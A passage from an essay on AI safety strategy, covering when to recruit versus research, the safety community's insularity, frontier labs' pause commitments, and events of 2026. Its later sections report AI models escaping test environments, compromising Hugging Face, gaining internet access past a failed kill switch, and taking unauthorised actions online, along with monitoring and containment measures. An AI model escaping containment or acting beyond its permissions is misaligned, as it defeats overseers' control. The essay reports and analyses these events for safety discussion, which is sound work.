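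In the 2025 essays, DiGiovanni also addresses capacity-building directly. He separates high-footprint forms, such as building a movement, from low-footprint forms, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively. He thinks both fail. A movement worried about AI can draw attention to AI, as OpenAI's history suggests. Even private study might backfire. Someone who spends an evening thinking about robust interventions instead of virtue ethics might later attempt something worse than they otherwise would have.

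That last example is hard to take seriously as a reason not to study. The essay *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* (2026) objects that it would be strange if trying to become less clueless were no better justified than acting at random. Learning can go wrong in any field, and the critic sees no reason why it should be useless only in altruism. The critic concedes that people who hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one may sometimes have to pay to avoid free information.

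*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an entry in an essay competition, offers a better reply. It compares taking an action A now with learning first and then choosing from options that still include A. Whatever people learn, they will choose something they then consider at least as good as A. So a person can have reason to learn first without knowing what they will discover, much as a patient can trust a doctor's conclusion without following the reasoning. The argument requires that learning not remove options and that its side effects not outweigh the benefit.

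Some kinds of capacity meet these two conditions better than others. Quiet research and savings can probably meet both while there is plenty of time. A large recruiting drive may not meet the condition on side effects, because it could lead to new AI companies. If time is short, even research can fail, because some options disappear while people study them. Whether movement-building helps or harms therefore still depends on ordinary evidence about what recruits go on to do. DiGiovanni's argument can't settle that question, because if it is sound, it counts equally against deciding to stop recruiting.

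### Which work should come early

Bostrom's other premise, that early gains compound, depends on how much time is left. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which came out five days before Bostrom's talk on crucial considerations, gives a fuller account of what should come first.

Ord's main reason to delay is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He also gives reasons to start early. Correcting a mistaken course early saves more effort, and a skill learned young is useful for longer. Money and recruits also have more time to grow, since money earns interest and recruits bring in other recruits. Some research has to be done in stages, one after another, though Ord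 was least certain how much this matters.

He concluded that movement-building, training and general planning should come first, and most specialised research later. Research in 2014 might plausibly have had less than a tenth of the value of the same research later, while work on growth or direction might have had ten times the value. An hour of early movement-building could produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He accepted that some early research was necessary, if only to learn which risks were credible and to attract people. One reader made the point about attracting people more bluntly, saying that those who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research.

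The numbers in this example are invented. A safety researcher can spend this year on research, which is worth one person-year, or on recruiting. A year of recruiting brings in an average of 0.25 recruits, and each recruit trains for a year and then works until the deadline. If the deadline is T years away, each recruit works for T − 2 years, so the average gain is 0.25 × (T − 2) person-years. This exceeds the one person-year of research given up only if T is more than 6.

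Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With 26 years to go, a year of recruiting in 2014 would have yielded six person-years of work. If the deadline turns out to be 2027, only 13 years remained and the yield was 2.75 person-years, so recruiting in 2014 was still the better choice. With that deadline, a year of recruiting stopped yielding more than a year of work around 2021, and a recruit who joins at the end of 2026 would still be in training at the deadline.

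The example leaves out nearsightedness. If research today is worth only a tenth of later research, as Ord thought plausible in 2014, recruiting is worthwhile whenever 0.25 × (T − 2) exceeds 0.1, so T need only exceed 2.4. But people see a threat better as it gets closer, so this discount should shrink as the deadline approaches. The example also leaves out recruits who recruit others. With these numbers and no further recruiting, Ord's hundredfold return would take 402 years, so his estimate depends heavily on exponential growth.

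### From overpopulation on Mars to 2027

Andrew Ng thought in 2015 that there was far more time than this. In an interview Grace included in *Superintelligence 29*, he said that AI might turn "evil" in hundreds of years, maybe thousands, and he was more worried about jobs. He argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and were still far worse than human translators.

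By contrast, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project all think, in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Before this update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

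Forecasts that change this quickly could reverse, and even the highest of these figures leaves a 35% chance that AI will not beat top experts by 2028. Suppose, again for illustration, that the deadline is equally likely to be two or twelve years away. Recruiting yields nothing in the first case and 2.5 person-years in the second. The average is 1.25 person-years, which is still slightly better than a year of research.

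Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that uncertainty about timing is a reason to prefer early work, and work on risks that may come early. A reader of Ord's essay gave one reason: if AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on its safety, and each will have contributed more. If a year of research is worth twice as much when the deadline is two years away, its average value in the example rises to 1.5, and research beats recruiting. So recruiting is a reasonable bet for someone who thinks at least ten years probably remain, but a poor one for someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast.

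One of Grace's readers suggested that researchers who shared Ng's view should say in advance what would change their minds, such as AI passing some test of human-like performance. This was a good idea, but by the numbers above, a warning would help recruiters only if it came more than six years before the deadline.

Opinions on the past decade still differ. When an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum reopened discussion of Ord's essay in January 2026, one commenter was reluctant to question a marked success, but leaned towards thinking that the movement should have put more into growth and less into research. Their reason was that it still seemed to have too little talent and power for big problems. Another said their answer depended largely on their view that people who expect AI very soon have too much influence over the discussion.

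### Are trained people still scarce?

Coefficient says it lacks people more than money, but AI may now be able to do some of their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

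This is strong evidence that AI can improve a model once somebody has defined the failure and a way to measure it, but weaker evidence about larger models or about dangers that nobody has learned to measure.

AI does worse at deciding what is worth trying. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, chance shifts a score by about five percentage points either way, so 60% is only modest evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, they scored near or below chance.

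If both results hold up, the scarcest people are those who can tell which problems matter and whether a proposed solution is any good. A newcomer who mainly runs experiments is easier to replace with an AI agent and a larger computing budget. Judgement also takes longer than a year to acquire, so the worked example is too optimistic about the recruits the field needs most. But a person with good judgement who can direct hundreds of agents may do far more in one year than a researcher could in 2014, so recruiting such a person late could still be worthwhile.

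### What cannot wait for better AI

Bostrom would leave the old questions of philosophy to more intelligent successors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against leaving every problem except AI safety for a safe superintelligence to solve. Some dangers, possibly including new weapons, may arrive before any superintelligence that people can trust. And some solutions are feasible only in advance, such as agreements to share power, which a government has much less reason to sign once it controls the strongest AI.

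Forethought's other reason is that people and institutions will not speed up along with technology. It imagines the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help, but the people they advised would still think at the usual speed.

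Forethought therefore recommends starting several kinds of work now. It wants data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, so that no one group can take control. It also wants governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for them to use advanced AI, and people to test AI tools for making decisions before they urgently need them. It recommends starting early on the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space, because new laws and institutions take time to create.

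Much of this needs informed people who already hold positions of influence more than new researchers. Briefing an official might take weeks, so it can help even with a two-year deadline, when recruiting a student would not. Briefing officials also fits Bostrom's view that preparedness depends on how well placed the key decision makers are to act.

But Forethought also wants to "empower responsible actors", including politicians and the heads of AI companies, which again raises the question of whether more capacity does good or harm. Open Philanthropy presumably thought it was doing something similar when it funded OpenAI in 2017.

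## Whether the safety community and AI companies can act on unwelcome findings

More capacity is less dangerous if the people who have it notice their mistakes and change course. Bostrom's samurai team does this on uncertain evidence and at great sacrifice. Pausing for two weeks after an accident and then resuming is sensible, but much easier.

### Who can afford to disagree

Critics of the AI safety community think the way it grows makes it bad at acting on unwelcome findings. Its organisations prefer people who already worry about AI, and a few funders pay for most of the work. Someone who came to doubt the whole enterprise would have to tell employers, friends and funders, who often know each other well. The community is therefore least likely to hear that its own work does harm.

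Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give this criticism some empirical support. They studied four places where the community forms its views: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, the close observation of how a group lives and works. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that effective altruists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. They open with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and then reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

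The study also notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It explains how the community holds together, but it doesn't examine rival communities in depth, so it can't show that this one is unusually closed. Its findings also don't imply that the community is wrong about AI.

Like-mindedness could make a group much more likely to miss a problem. In an invented example, ten people read a flawed plan, and each has a 20% chance of spotting the flaw. If they think independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they reason so alike that they all spot it or all miss it, the chance is 20%. Fear has a similar effect. If the ten think independently but anyone who spots the flaw has only a 30% chance of daring to mention it, the chance that the group hears about it is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%.

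Carla Cremer, the former FHI scholar, and Luke Kemp reported that kind of fear. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that research on existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, the oldest and most influential in the field, and argued that it mixes moral values into what looks like scientific analysis. In a post about the paper's reception, they said they had written 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, around half of them chosen as likely sceptics. They also said that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders, and that others had agreed with the paper privately but asked not to be named.

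Funders replied under the post. MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to pay for in-depth criticism of effective altruism. Someone writing for Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned of angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". These replies are decent evidence that the funders did not plan to punish anyone. But scholars who fear losing a grant keep just as quiet even if that fear is mistaken.

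Some of the hostility may have been about the paper's quality. One reader found it poorly argued and too broad, and said it ignored the case for speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. The reader thought people who consistently argue badly should eventually lose funding, but conceded that a field has to judge attacks on its framework from inside that framework. Cremer and Kemp had asked for more varied funders, less reliance on technology billionaires and protection for whistle-blowers. FTX collapsed less than a year later. Those reforms might not have exposed the fraud, but they would have left the community less dependent on FTX.

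There is also a reasonable case for hiring like-minded people. *casebash's Shortform* discusses three people who left a safety-minded organisation to do work that speeds up AI. Such departures give funders less reason to support the organisation, and casebash concludes that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic makes this worry hard to dismiss. An organisation could address it by asking recruits to care about the outcome while leaving them free to disagree about everything else, though interviewers may find it hard to distinguish such disagreement from indifference to the outcome.

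### Has the community changed its mind?

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes the more radical accusation that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to transcend human limits. On her account, transhumanists found in the early 2000s that open enthusiasm put people off, so they began to stress safety while still working toward the same technologies. She calls this inoculation, admitting a project's flaws early to protect it from attack. If she is right, the community can accept any finding about AI except that nobody should build it.

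Her evidence for continuity is good. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association, and in 2002 Yudkowsky's institute was asking for donations to bring about superintelligence as the best way to help humanity. The claim of a disguise is weaker, because she treats warnings about a technology as a way of promoting it, so almost any warning would support her claim.

Her account does not easily explain what Yudkowsky's institute did next. It gave up trying to build superintelligence and worked on how to make it safe. In 2020 it told supporters that its main line of research had largely failed, and in 2024 it turned to campaigning. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt. The institute has abandoned its central project twice, which is closer to the samurai than anything else in the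 community's record. However, it had no investors or product to lose, and it made the second change only after the research had disappointed its own staff.

The safety community also disagrees openly about whether the leading AI companies should be doing what they do. *aog's Shortform* describes two influential camps. One, around Yudkowsky's institute, wants to pause or stop AI, and the other, around Redwood, METR and Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques.

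Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how a narrow circle can still steer research. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network by working out what its internal parts do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the rush into it "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of this research in 2025. Anthropic's team changed direction in December 2026, as Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, so it now prefers safety work that can prove useful within 18 months. Both groups acted on a disappointing result in work they had championed, though it took years, and slow progress seems to have persuaded them more than outside critics did.

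A reader replied to Transformer that the picture of a closed world is out of date. Most researchers who go through MATS, a large training programme, publish at a main academic conference, and the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario have worked closely with the best-known advocates of treating AI as a normal technology. Conference reviewers check methods, but they seldom ask whether a field should exist in its present form. Transformer also published the complaint even though Coefficient is its main funder, which is some evidence of openness to criticism.

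The safety community can evidently drop a research programme or revise a forecast. There is less evidence that it can act on doubts about its funders, and the fear that Cremer and Kemp described would make such doubts hard to detect.

### Promises to stop

AI companies have much more to lose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies' written commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready.

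In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

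Keeping that promise would fully meet Bostrom's test, since OpenAI would be giving up its main work based on a forecast. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough and close enough. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, some project may already meet the time condition. OpenAI has kept competing, and in August 2026 both it and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market.

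Anthropic's promise was more detailed. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability with safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 Anthropic accepted the moderate burden of applying the stricter third level to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed it. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed that level's security requirements to exclude protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

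The third version, from February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it publishes safety goals and regular risk reports. It still says it would delay development in some circumstances, chiefly if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

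Bostrom had made a similar point about races in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), written with Dafoe and Flynn. They ask what any government or company should want from AI policy, whatever its moral views. One of their criteria is how much good-quality effort goes into safety. They warn that a race would make developers less willing to accept delays for testing or to use control methods that take computing power or reduce performance. They therefore want better ways to coordinate, including stronger global institutions. They also want the people in charge to combine technical understanding and wisdom with speed and adaptability. This is a fuller account of good governance than the three paragraphs in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom largely relied on the virtue of the team.

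An example with invented numbers shows when Anthropic's argument works. A careful company has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Its careless rival has a 40% chance of being first, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. The total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%. A long pause would cut the careful company's own risk to 3% but also halve its chance of being first, so the total would rise to 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.9%. A short pause with the same safety gain would reduce the total risk as long as the company kept at least a 43% chance of being first. If both companies paused and each cut its risk by two percentage points, the total would fall to 5%.

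The argument depends on the company actually being more careful than its rival. If the rival's risk is also 5%, even the long pause reduces the total risk, to 4.4%. Every leading company has an incentive to think its rivals are worse. Dropping the promise might reflect an honest change of view, but Anthropic dropped it when keeping it had become expensive, which is when Bostrom expected motivated scepticism.

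### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause had two causes. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that an unreleased model called Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had promised since April 2025 to have safeguards during development for any model at that level, even one it never planned to release. The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of their internal safety group.

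OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It examined the runs one by one before restarting. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a good deal of work on Astra.

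During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI deserves credit for acting on what it called preliminary evidence. But it kept both Astra and its general approach to training, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November, a short delay by Bostrom's standard. Its continued spending on monitoring is perhaps a better sign, because Bostrom and his co-authors expected a race to eliminate that kind of cost. OpenAI also had other reasons to slow down. In *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026), Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom said that more OpenAI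 researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after a research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. The incident happened about a month after OpenAI announced its improved barriers, so the first repairs had not been enough.

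Three days before work resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it. A full safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, was still a goal. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also required one review before staff could use a research model and another before release. These changes are substantial, but they followed a failure that nobody could dispute and make the existing approach safer without replacing it, so the second pause tested OpenAI's judgement less than the first.

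Anthropic's conduct that summer was less clear. In mid-August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Two incidents had prompted the pause. In one, an outside testing environment gave models internet access by mistake. In the other, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. By 1 September Anthropic had resumed most of the work under new safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

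### Doubts inside the companies

A harder case arose on November 24, when Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

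OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The second point is sound, because the summer's incidents happened in testing, before any release. If the staff are right, a company that keeps such a model for its own research avoids only some of the dangers.

This case comes closest to Bostrom's example, since it involves doubts that reasonable insiders dispute and models that are very expensive to make. Neither company has met the test so far, because "could slow" and "may hold back" commit them to nothing. The report does show that employees are willing to voice the doubts, whereas a project that behaved like Bostrom's octopus would have explained them away.

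Outside evaluators could make such doubts harder for managers to ignore. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

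The comparison with banks is too generous, since a bank examiner has a regulator's power. METR can embarrass Anthropic but has no authority to halt a training run, and a delayed report may arrive after the company has trained the next model. METR also has close ties to the safety community. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and Transformer reports that it has hired from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. It may therefore be better placed to catch a company breaking its own rules than to notice an assumption that everyone in the field shares. Even so, having six people who can read internal evidence and publish what they find is a real improvement on a promise that only the company can check.

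### Keeping a discovery secret

Bostrom also demanded that AI projects keep dangerous findings secret. Anthropic and OpenAI did this on 5 December 2026, when their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but named no algorithms and withheld the companies' methods. The companies had told the US government first. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

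The two companies gave up credit for a remarkable result, at least for now, but kept the models that produced it. This shows that they can keep a finding secret, but it is little evidence of whether either would abandon a dangerous design. They don't keep everything secret, either. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on a different branch of cryptography, including a new attack.

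Secrecy makes outside criticism harder. Cremer and Kemp wanted effective altruists to "stop classifying everything as info hazards", and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes requiring researchers to share their work publicly so that outsiders can challenge it. Such a rule would have been dangerous here. As a partial substitute, the companies let governments check the claim, and Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, so others can probably make them too, and withholding the methods mainly gives others time to replace the vulnerable systems.
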